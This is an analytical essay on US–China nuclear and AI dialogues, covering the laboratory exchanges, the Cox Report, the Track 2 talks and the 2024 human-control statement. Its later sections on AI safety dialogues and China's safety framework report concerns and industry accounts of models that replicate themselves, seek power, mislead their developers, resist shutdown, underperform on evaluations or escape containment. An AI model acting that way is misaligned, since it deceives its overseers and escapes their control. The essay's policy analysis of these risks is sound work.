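The test series explains well when China signed the treaty but less well why it signed, because its weapons designers could have used more data. Hecker thinks a lack of test data is still the main limit on China's arsenal. He also noticed that Chinese weapons scientists accepted the end of testing more readily than Americans or Russians did, which fits Johnston's argument. The academies' dialogue probably helped train people who made it easier for China to join the treaty, but nobody has identified a Chinese decision in 1996 that would have been different without the dialogue.

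In May 1994 Hecker also passed information to Washington, reporting in a paper for Charles Curtis that his hosts were certain about the treaty. Curtis was the under secretary of energy and had just approved the work on Russian plutonium. Du's forecast did not commit China to anything, but it included the unwelcome news of further tests, which someone who only wanted to please would have left out. The forecast proved correct more than two years later.

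### From Lop Nur to joint projects

The laboratory contacts owed much to Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who had worked in the same Copenhagen research group as a future Los Alamos scientist in the 1960s. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew, the first Westerner to see the site, walked through its tunnels and took home pieces of drill core, because American analysts needed to know how the local rock transmits seismic waves. His hosts asked for help with electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without a code. The US Energy Department refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it.

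Five more Americans visited Lop Nur and several CAEP sites in June 1990. Only two were weapons scientists; the other three worked on foreign intelligence. China published almost nothing about its arsenal, so granting this access meant giving up some secrecy, which made it a credible signal. But the access had limits. CAEP conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in October 1994 while Hu Side was hosting Hecker's group in Mianyang, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

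Hecker believes the Chinese mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories recruit people and do research, and cared less about particular weapons secrets. His view may be generous, but it fits their later decision to build CAEP into a science laboratory with its own graduate school. The Americans wanted to know whether China's nuclear material was safe from theft. Hecker had found security at a civilian institute in Beijing lax or non-existent.

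The State Department authorised an exchange between the laboratories in July 1994. That autumn CAEP proposed eight subjects, including laser fusion, shock-wave physics and safeguards for nuclear material. Washington confined the work to arms control and non-proliferation, with some energy and environmental research, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Each side paid for its own contribution, unlike in the American–Russian programme. Hecker complained that under this supervision Los Alamos could not follow up the physics it had discussed with Chinese weapons scientists, and so lost its close ties with them.

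Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. Scientists from both countries compared computer models that trace airborne material back to its source, a technique for verifying the test ban. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, American scientists explained how their laboratories advise the government on nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. A CAEP representative concluded that China needed its weapons experts to advise its government in the same way, saying "the government has to listen to us". China issued new export rules that week, too soon for the workshop to have influenced them, but Prindle reports that the American embassy valued the workshop as its only access to the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

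The Chinese turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both sides record mining blasts with seismometers, so that analysts could tell the blasts apart from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared, reasonably after the long argument over Soviet yields, that the data would help outsiders work out the yields of past explosions.

The largest project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body in Beijing. It showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to guard and account for nuclear material with a single system. The Chinese provided a vault-type room, real nuclear material and instruments that measure the material without opening or damaging it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and accounting software. CAEP also took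 part, so the Americans could hope its weapons sites would adopt the same methods.

### The Cox Report and its critics

That same month the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. In October 1998 the committee also took up espionage at the nuclear laboratories. Its main evidence dated from 1995, when a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

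The committee finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May. The chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including all of the most advanced American ones, and that the information had helped China build and test modern weapons. According to the chapter, China obtained it through espionage, the study of open publications, and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American laboratories.

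By then the *New York Times* had reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory had dismissed a Taiwanese-born scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and received an apology from the judge. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker, who used to work at Los Alamos and is not a neutral source, still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

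The most authoritative review came from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999. The panel confirmed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. It thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads, and it saw no effect yet on China's deployed missiles. It recommended studying the value of laboratory contacts before deciding their future.

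A Stanford group was harsher. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found in *The Cox Committee Report* that some of the committee's facts were wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted, according to Hecker's summary. They also complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. The Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* reported that the committee had relied heavily on the more alarming of two conflicting assessments by Energy Department officials. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky objected that the committee never compared the losses from scientific contact with the gains. These critics had a stake in scientific contact with China. Panofsky had worked with Chinese physicists since the 1970s, and another member of the group came from Livermore,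 one of the three laboratories in the exchange.

The committee's defenders pointed out that its members, from both parties, had unanimously found security at the laboratories lax. The House Armed Services Committee's *Preventing Nuclear Espionage* (1999) used that finding to call for reform of the Energy Department. The complaint about security and the Jeremiah panel's findings can both be right. The case against the exchange itself is much weaker. A Livermore report written in response, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), described elaborate controls on the meetings from the start. The dates support this defense, because the informant produced his documents a year before the first workshop. If scientists revealed the secrets in conversation, they must have done so during the looser visits of the previous fifteen years, and nobody has shown that they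 did.

The exchange ended anyway. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories.

### Two words in a letter

By late 2003 relations had recovered, and in January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume the exchanges. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, had already written to say that his side was willing. But General Qian Shaojun, the head of Chinese weapons research, wanted the letter to state that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because officials believed the Cox Report had shown otherwise.

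Hu explained that Qian would not give way because he needed the word "beneficial" in writing to restore his scientists' reputation. Chinese media had spread the American allegations, and much of the Chinese public believed them. People who had spent their lives building China's bomb found that even relatives thought they had copied it. The American officials who refused to write the word may have seen it as only a courtesy. Barack Obama said as a candidate in 2008 that he favoured resuming the exchange, but his administration would not put Qian's conditions in writing either.

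Cooperation with China's civilian institutes resumed. The institute that had hosted the 1998 demonstration held another in May 2005, and before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved security at eight sites with radioactive material. In 2011 they agreed to build a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing, which opened in 2016. This cooperation is the best candidate for a lasting result of the laboratory exchange, since the subject and the institute were the same and the work outlasted the events of 1999. But the centre came out of Obama's nuclear security summits, which would have pushed China in that direction even without the earlier demonstration. By 2020 cooperation at the centre had slowed considerably.

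Much less is known about the military sites, which were Hecker's original concern. He credits the cooperation with greatly improving security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he also writes that the Americans are not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost their direct connection to it. The second statement is more convincing. Meanwhile, CAEP continued the work with the Russian weapons institutes that it had begun in the early 1990s.

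### Talking about nuclear strategy, 2004 to 2019

The United States still had no official talks with China about nuclear weapons, so in 2004 it began to pay for unofficial ones. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency provided almost all the money. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, soon took over organising the talks, with two Chinese partners linked to the army and the foreign ministry. The dialogue was Track 1.5, open to serving military officers as well as civilian officials, and it usually met twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) is a review of the dialogue by two long-time participants.

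The first difficulty was vocabulary. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first or by racing to build more. The Chinese took the term to cover the whole relationship, including whether Washington would accept China's rise. The participants needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of such terms. Officers from the missile force did not attend the early rounds. When they began attending, they sat silently along the walls, but they later joined the table and presented papers.

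The Americans learned more once the Chinese delegates were willing to disagree in front of foreigners. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The delegates revealed that Beijing had debated whether it could keep this promise if American conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear forces, and had decided to leave it in place. Some doubted that China would keep it in such a war. The delegates also said that China would answer a strike on its nuclear forces with everything it had left, which was an important warning for Americans who imagined that a nuclear war could be limited.

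The Chinese scientists said repeatedly that China would not seek parity with the United States, but warned that better American missile defences and conventional weapons would force it to build more warheads, which it could afford to do. Hecker puts the Chinese arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads today, up from a few hundred, and the US government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 5,200, so the build-up has not contradicted the statement about parity, but the warning was more useful. Because the warning was also an argument against missile defence, an analyst at the time would have struggled to tell whether it was a forecast or a bargaining position. The build-up alone doesn't prove that American weapons caused it.

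The dialogue failed to achieve Washington's main aim, which was to move to official talks. China never honoured a 2006 presidential commitment to begin them. In 2010 the Americans offered an official briefing on their new nuclear policy, and Beijing declined. After a friendly summit in 2013 the organisers were ready to draft an agenda, but Chinese officials said they would talk "when the conditions are ripe", without saying what the conditions were. As the weaker nuclear power, China expected demands for information that it preferred to keep secret. Several Chinese participants argued for official talks, but one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us".

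The dialogue may have made official talks less likely. The Chinese began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. China refused an official American briefing on a missile defence radar in South Korea, but its delegates questioned the Americans closely about the same system at a Track 1.5 session. China therefore got much of the benefit of negotiating without taking on the obligations.

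China did not host its Beijing session in 2018, and no Chinese missile officers came to Hawaii in May 2019. The Americans suspended the dialogue that year, citing the missed sessions, the falling seniority of the delegates and China's refusal to hold official talks. The sponsor gave China until March 2020 to reschedule, but it did not. Some of the absences may have had innocent causes, such as visa problems or American sanctions on Chinese officials. The suspension was understandable, since Washington had warned for years that it might withdraw, but it closed a rare channel to the Chinese missile force as relations were getting worse.

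For the American government, the dialogue was more than cosmetic engagement but less than a durable signal. Officials shaped its agenda and heard what happened at each round. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, examined such talks as a source for a congressionally mandated assessment of China's nuclear forces. Santoro and Gromoll do not identify an American decision that changed as a result of the dialogue. They had strong reason to mention one, since they took part in the dialogue and the Pentagon agency that had funded it also sponsored their review.

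### What outlasted the breaks

Personal relationships survived both breaks. After 1999, CAEP's scientists could no longer deal with the laboratories, but they kept meeting the academies' committee. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and for nearly two decades held workshops with Hu Side and his colleagues to exchange views on North Korea's bomb. After the Pacific Forum's dialogue stopped, academics from both countries met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes recent unofficial talks on nuclear issues. They could continue because universities and academies need less from their governments than weapons laboratories do, but after 2013 tighter rules on foreign travel kept most of Hecker's Chinese participants at home.

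In 2008, the two sides of the academies' dialogue also published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms. Santoro (2022), in *二轨和1.5轨中美战略核对话*, a review of the unofficial talks, describes it as the product of years of meetings. China later led the five recognised nuclear powers in writing an official glossary. Santoro calls this a similar effort and doesn't claim that the first glossary led to the second, but Chinese experts certainly had experience of such work by then. Americans and Chinese later tried the same method for AI terms.

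Shared concepts were less secure than shared definitions, because governments can stop using a concept. By the later rounds of the Pacific Forum's dialogue, the Chinese had largely accepted the American idea of strategic stability, but the Trump administration was dropping the term at about the same time.

The Americans never regained access to the weapons sites, and joint work with CAEP's laboratories did not resume. Such access and joint work had required each government to defend the contact at home, which neither could easily do after 1999. In 2014 Hui Zhang was still urging the laboratories to restart the exchange, beginning with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

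## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese experts began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, the same year the Americans suspended their dialogue with China on nuclear strategy. Its hosts are the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants came to agree that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Some participants believe their work led to this statement, but there is little evidence that it did.

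Several participants described the dialogue's history in a public discussion, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, traced it to a conference session on AI that her centre hosted in July 2019. After the session, Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries could hold talks on the subject. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, said he and his colleagues were worried about an arms race at a time when Washington and Beijing barely discussed AI. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest paid for the meetings.

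The teams have met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth, held in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

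This is a Track 2 dialogue, but its members know their governments well. Colin Kahl, who became head of the American team in about 2023, had been Biden's under secretary of defence for policy. His colleague Ryan Hass had helped run Xi's last state visit to the United States.

### Memos and war games

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that the Chinese army doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems quickly, they may be tempted to skip their own safety checks to keep up, and Chinese planners may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo that shows a good grasp of the failures weakens this reason for skipping checks. However, it shows only what the experts who wrote it understand, and their army may still rush to deploy AI systems.

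The teams also discussed hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote many of them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The first were short cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by mistake, and they soon included nuclear weapons. Later, when the participants met in person, Americans and Chinese played war games on mixed teams. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers worried each side most.

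The Americans also learned that their Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, did not expect current methods to produce it, though Xiao said that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about this. An American official who assumes that Beijing is racing to build such a system would want to know about these doubts, although the Chinese participants could have expressed them without holding them.

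The Americans learned less about military practice. During the public discussion, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that the United States had published its policies and that the dialogue was still waiting for China to do the same. In more than five years of meetings, neither side had tested a system or inspected anything belonging to the other, so the dialogue had nothing like the British temperature readings in Moscow or the seismic records from Kazakhstan.

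### Two glossaries

The most tangible product of the dialogue is a pair of glossaries, one by each team, usually called a joint glossary. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American team published its first version on 30 August 2024, added nine terms in March 2025 and added one more in January 2026. The nine terms came out of a meeting in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks there, and then each defined the same nine. Xiao said that the official glossary of the five recognised nuclear powers, published in 2022 after ten years of work, had encouraged them to try.

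Some of the American definitions are very specific. A "catastrophic risk", for instance, is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or habitable environment unusable. "Meaningful human control" of a weapon has three parts:

- the operators make informed, conscious decisions about using it
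- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the action is lawful
- the designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have the training to control it

Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese glossary, said that the teams were trying to find out where and why their ideas of human control differed, not to agree on one definition of this phrase.

### The meeting in Thailand

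In May 2024 a separate group of Americans and Chinese, convened by the organisation INHR, met in Thailand to discuss military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is based on interviews with two of the Americans. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was the unnamed former official mentioned in the first section, who assumed, without minding, that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans.

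This group had already drafted definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. By 2024 it was writing standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused an imaginary country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this explanation unless the weapon's owner had already done extensive work on safety and openness. The former official thought the exercise had convinced the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough. A discussion of acceptable error rates went badly when a Chinese official, who may have been joking, suggested that 75 per cent safety would do and asked whether that would mean "one dead American".

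The American members met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Such direct access to a government is unusual, but neither man named a Pentagon decision that had changed as a result.

### The official talks of 2024

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already announced in June 2023 that the White House would seek a global agreement that AI must never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. On 15 November that year, Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Sullivan recalls in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for them.

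The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no agreement beyond generalities. "It was shambolic," Hass said in a Brookings podcast two years later. He blamed poor preparation, which had left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda and goals.

The composition of the delegations supports this. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, although the ministry's arms control department negotiates on global AI governance. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior technology officials. A Chinese analyst writing in Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, while the Americans had come for a specialist discussion of AI risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained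 about American restrictions on their AI industry. The analyst called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", though he thought a calm meeting was a success of sorts given the state of relations. He expected a second round, but the Biden administration never held one.

That September, at a conference in Seoul, China declined to endorse a text that included human control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary included the same point. It was the first time China had said this, according to NHPR (2024), an American radio network.

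A reporter asked Sullivan that day how Beijing came to change its mind after Seoul. He replied that he could not speak for the Chinese and that the two governments had not reached this agreement at Woodside (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China may have disliked something else in the Seoul text or preferred to make the concession directly to the American president.

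### Did the idea come from the experts?

Kahl said at the public discussion in January 2025 that participants in the dialogue had come to agree that humans should stay in control of nuclear launches. He said he was proud that the two presidents had then endorsed this aim, but he did not quite claim that the dialogue had caused their statement. Forrest went further, saying that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

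Forrest is almost certainly wrong about the glossary. The American team published it eleven weeks before the Lima meeting, and by then the governments had been negotiating for many months.

Kahl's suggestion deserves more attention because the experts recorded their agreement before the presidents did. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But by then Sullivan had been pursuing the idea in public for ten months, and official negotiations on it had probably begun too. Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the presidents' sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though he told PBS that it took nearly a year. The Woodside summit was a year and a day before Lima, so the negotiations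 began shortly before or shortly after Woodside, and on either account before the experts announced their agreement.

The experts may have agreed in private much earlier. They discussed AI and nuclear weapons in their first scenarios and published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, so the principle may have passed from the dialogue to the White House. It could also have gone the other way, since Kahl came to the dialogue from the administration that was promoting it. In that case, the dialogue's contribution may have been to give Chinese experts an early, unofficial account of the American position, which they could explain to officials in Beijing.

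No Chinese official has publicly described such a briefing. In the June 2026 report, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, credits the two presidents with the consensus and presents Track 2 as a way to build on it. Sullivan's article calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for contact between governments, and it does not credit the talks with the nuclear sentence. Officials have a reason to play down outside help, and participants and their donors have a reason to exaggerate it. There is no document for the Lima statement comparable to the resolution in which the Soviet party leadership endorsed the scientists' agreement on seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

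Two events also suggest that the dialogue had little influence on officials in 2024. The experts had been working out how to hold such conversations since 2019, and in April Brookings hoped that official and unofficial talks would inform each other. But the Geneva meeting a few weeks later went badly for lack of basic preparation. In September the Chinese government declined to endorse the Seoul text, even though Chinese experts had accepted the nuclear principle by the spring.

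The former official from the Thailand meeting made a more modest and more believable claim. He thought AI would probably not have been on the Woodside agenda without Track 2 dialogues, because the subject is so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. This fits Sullivan's account, since he and his counterpart could have prepared the proposal after their staff had learned from the dialogues. But the former official is anonymous and has a stake in the claim, and by late 2023 ChatGPT had made AI an obvious topic for any summit.

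The dialogue's influence on the Lima statement is therefore plausible but unproven. China's position did change, but the best-documented cause is the official negotiation.

### A promise that nobody can check

The Lima statement includes no provision for verification. The two governments neither arranged inspections nor exchanged technical information about their command systems, and it is hard to see what an inspector would look for. Sullivan points out that counting missiles is much easier than counting algorithms or working out everything an algorithm can do.

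The sentence also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. A president who has a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation formally controls the decision, but he would probably fail the American glossary's test for meaningful human control because he could not know enough about the situation to make an informed choice. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun accepts that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries divide the process into steps, identify the risks at each one and agree on which uses to rule out.

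Sullivan answered in Lima that the governments had to start somewhere. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on anything in either field, though he did not think either side was about to give AI control of its weapons. He later added that the sentence had been harder to obtain than it looked, because the Chinese are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and Russia, China's partner, had opposed similar language elsewhere.

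If he is right about Russia, China slightly strained its relations with Moscow by making the statement. That shows that Beijing saw some value in it, but not that Beijing will keep its word, since an insincere promise would have annoyed Moscow just as much. A better reason to believe the promise is that neither government would normally want a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf, so neither has much reason to lie. The exception would be a government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders and wanted its missiles to retaliate automatically. China has long worried about the survival of its smaller arsenal, so its promise is slightly more informative than the American one.

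Critics also doubt that anyone uses the glossary. China Focus complains that no mechanism exists to pass the definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, and suggests that NIST and its Chinese counterpart each appoint a liaison to the dialogue. The complaint is fair, and the glossary carries a notice that none of its definitions is official. But a link to NIST might achieve less than China Focus expects. China Focus describes the glossary as more precise than anything the American government has produced on AI terms, yet the American team took many of its definitions from Pentagon directives and other official papers, so NIST would learn little from them. The glossaries are more likely to help a negotiator who needs to know what the other side means by a word, though neither government has said that its negotiators used them.

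R. David Edelman, another American member of the dialogue and a former official, defended Track 2 more generally in the Brookings podcast. He said officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore ideas that governments can pick up or disown. This is a good argument for such meetings, but he did not name an idea from this dialogue that officials had picked up.

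### The understanding in Shenzhen

Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance that Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, would honour the agreement. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI, and in November they met again in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that the two had reached an understanding on military AI. The understanding went well beyond nuclear weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent counted it among the trip's major achievements.

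Bessent first described the understanding as meaning that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. VOA reported that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks, and neither news report included confirmation from the Chinese side. Trump was vaguer, saying publicly that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

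On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. The declaration was an obvious opportunity to put human control of nuclear weapons in writing, but it did not mention the subject. Russia's earlier opposition might explain the omission, since Putin had to approve the text, but it would not explain why Trump and Xi published nothing on the subject themselves.

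Five months earlier, Sun had recommended in the Tsinghua report that the two countries extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons. He thought Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president might help. Sun's advice may not have influenced what happened in Shenzhen, since Bessent's version is much broader than Sun's proposal and Bessent did not mention the dialogue.

If Bessent's account is accurate, it covers nuclear weapons, since using one is surely a major military operation. The principle of 2024 would then have survived a change of American president and a year of disputes between the two countries over trade and chips, which would be some evidence that the commitment can last. However, commanders have no text to follow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless the two governments define which decisions humans must make, officers under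 the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

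## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their red lines

Since October 2023, prominent AI scientists from China and the West have met five times at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to agree on limits for the most capable AI systems. The dialogues are best known for five red lines that participants drew up in Beijing in March 2024. A red line is a behaviour or capability that the signatories say no AI system should have. Chinese regulators and several AI companies now warn of much the same things. Despite the similarity, the dates of the texts suggest that most of the wording came from sources other than the dialogues.

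### Five meetings

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Their statement appeared in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, the day before a British summit on AI safety. The statement's 19 signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require outside audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines and shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy, but did not yet say what the lines should be.

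They did so at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The hosts were the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The 24 signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from an American developer of frontier models. In plain words, the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are:

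- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system as capable as itself, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- It should not make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
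- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The last red line protects the others, since a safety test is of little use if the model can fool the tester. On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's own account, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

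That September the group met in Venice with the Berggruen Institute, which also helps to fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and discussed how governments could enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. The signatories also asked for research into ways for states to check each other's claims, such as software audit trails and mechanisms on AI chips.

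Futurism complained that the Venice statement said plenty about remedies but was vague about the risks. This is a little unfair, because the signatories referred readers to the Beijing list for the risks. But the remedies were vague too, since the signatories did not propose a level for any threshold or a test for whether a model had reached it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the fourth meeting, on AI deception, in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories now claimed that some existing systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls, and they called for red lines that outsiders could verify. They again met senior Chinese officials. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described the result as the first global call to keep AI under human control, although the Ditchley signatories had made much the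 same call two years earlier.

The most recent statement is narrower. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (3 June 2026) reports its warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow soon after. Kimmel's respondents rated misuse by non-state actors among the best topics for US–China talks. But Bessent had already said in May that official talks would aim to keep powerful models from such actors, so the scientists may have been following their governments here.

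### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, a larger group of more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore, alongside a machine-learning conference, to agree on what researchers should study, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists Bengio as first author and divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

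Rivals can agree on a research agenda more easily than on a list of prohibitions, because a laboratory can adopt an agenda without admitting that any of its products is dangerous. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has contributors from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Because agreement on the agenda requires no such admission, a government can learn very little from it about what a rival intends to do, and any value it has is scientific.

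### China's safety framework

The Chinese document closest to the red lines is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and recommends countermeasures. TC260, a national standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, and the second in 2025. It released the third on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

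According to a Chinese law professor quoted in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the first version of the framework dealt with flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. The second added wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and the third concentrates on robots and on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the framework warns that AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. The first version already contained this warning.

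TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. Its preface describes AI as showing a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement" and raises the question of whether its development could outrun human foresight and control. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the framework also lists deception and disobedience as risks of the models themselves, and discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on evaluations, or broke out of containment. MIRI, an American research institute, collected such passages to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection makes Chinese policy look more focused on these dangers than it is.

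The rest of the framework covers many risks that the scientists never mentioned. According to OhmyNews, these include ideological security, cognitive warfare and damage to cultural diversity. Version 3.0 also classifies supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. An American negotiator who read only MIRI's extracts might not know that the framework lists the effects of American chip policy alongside rogue models.

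### Which text came first?

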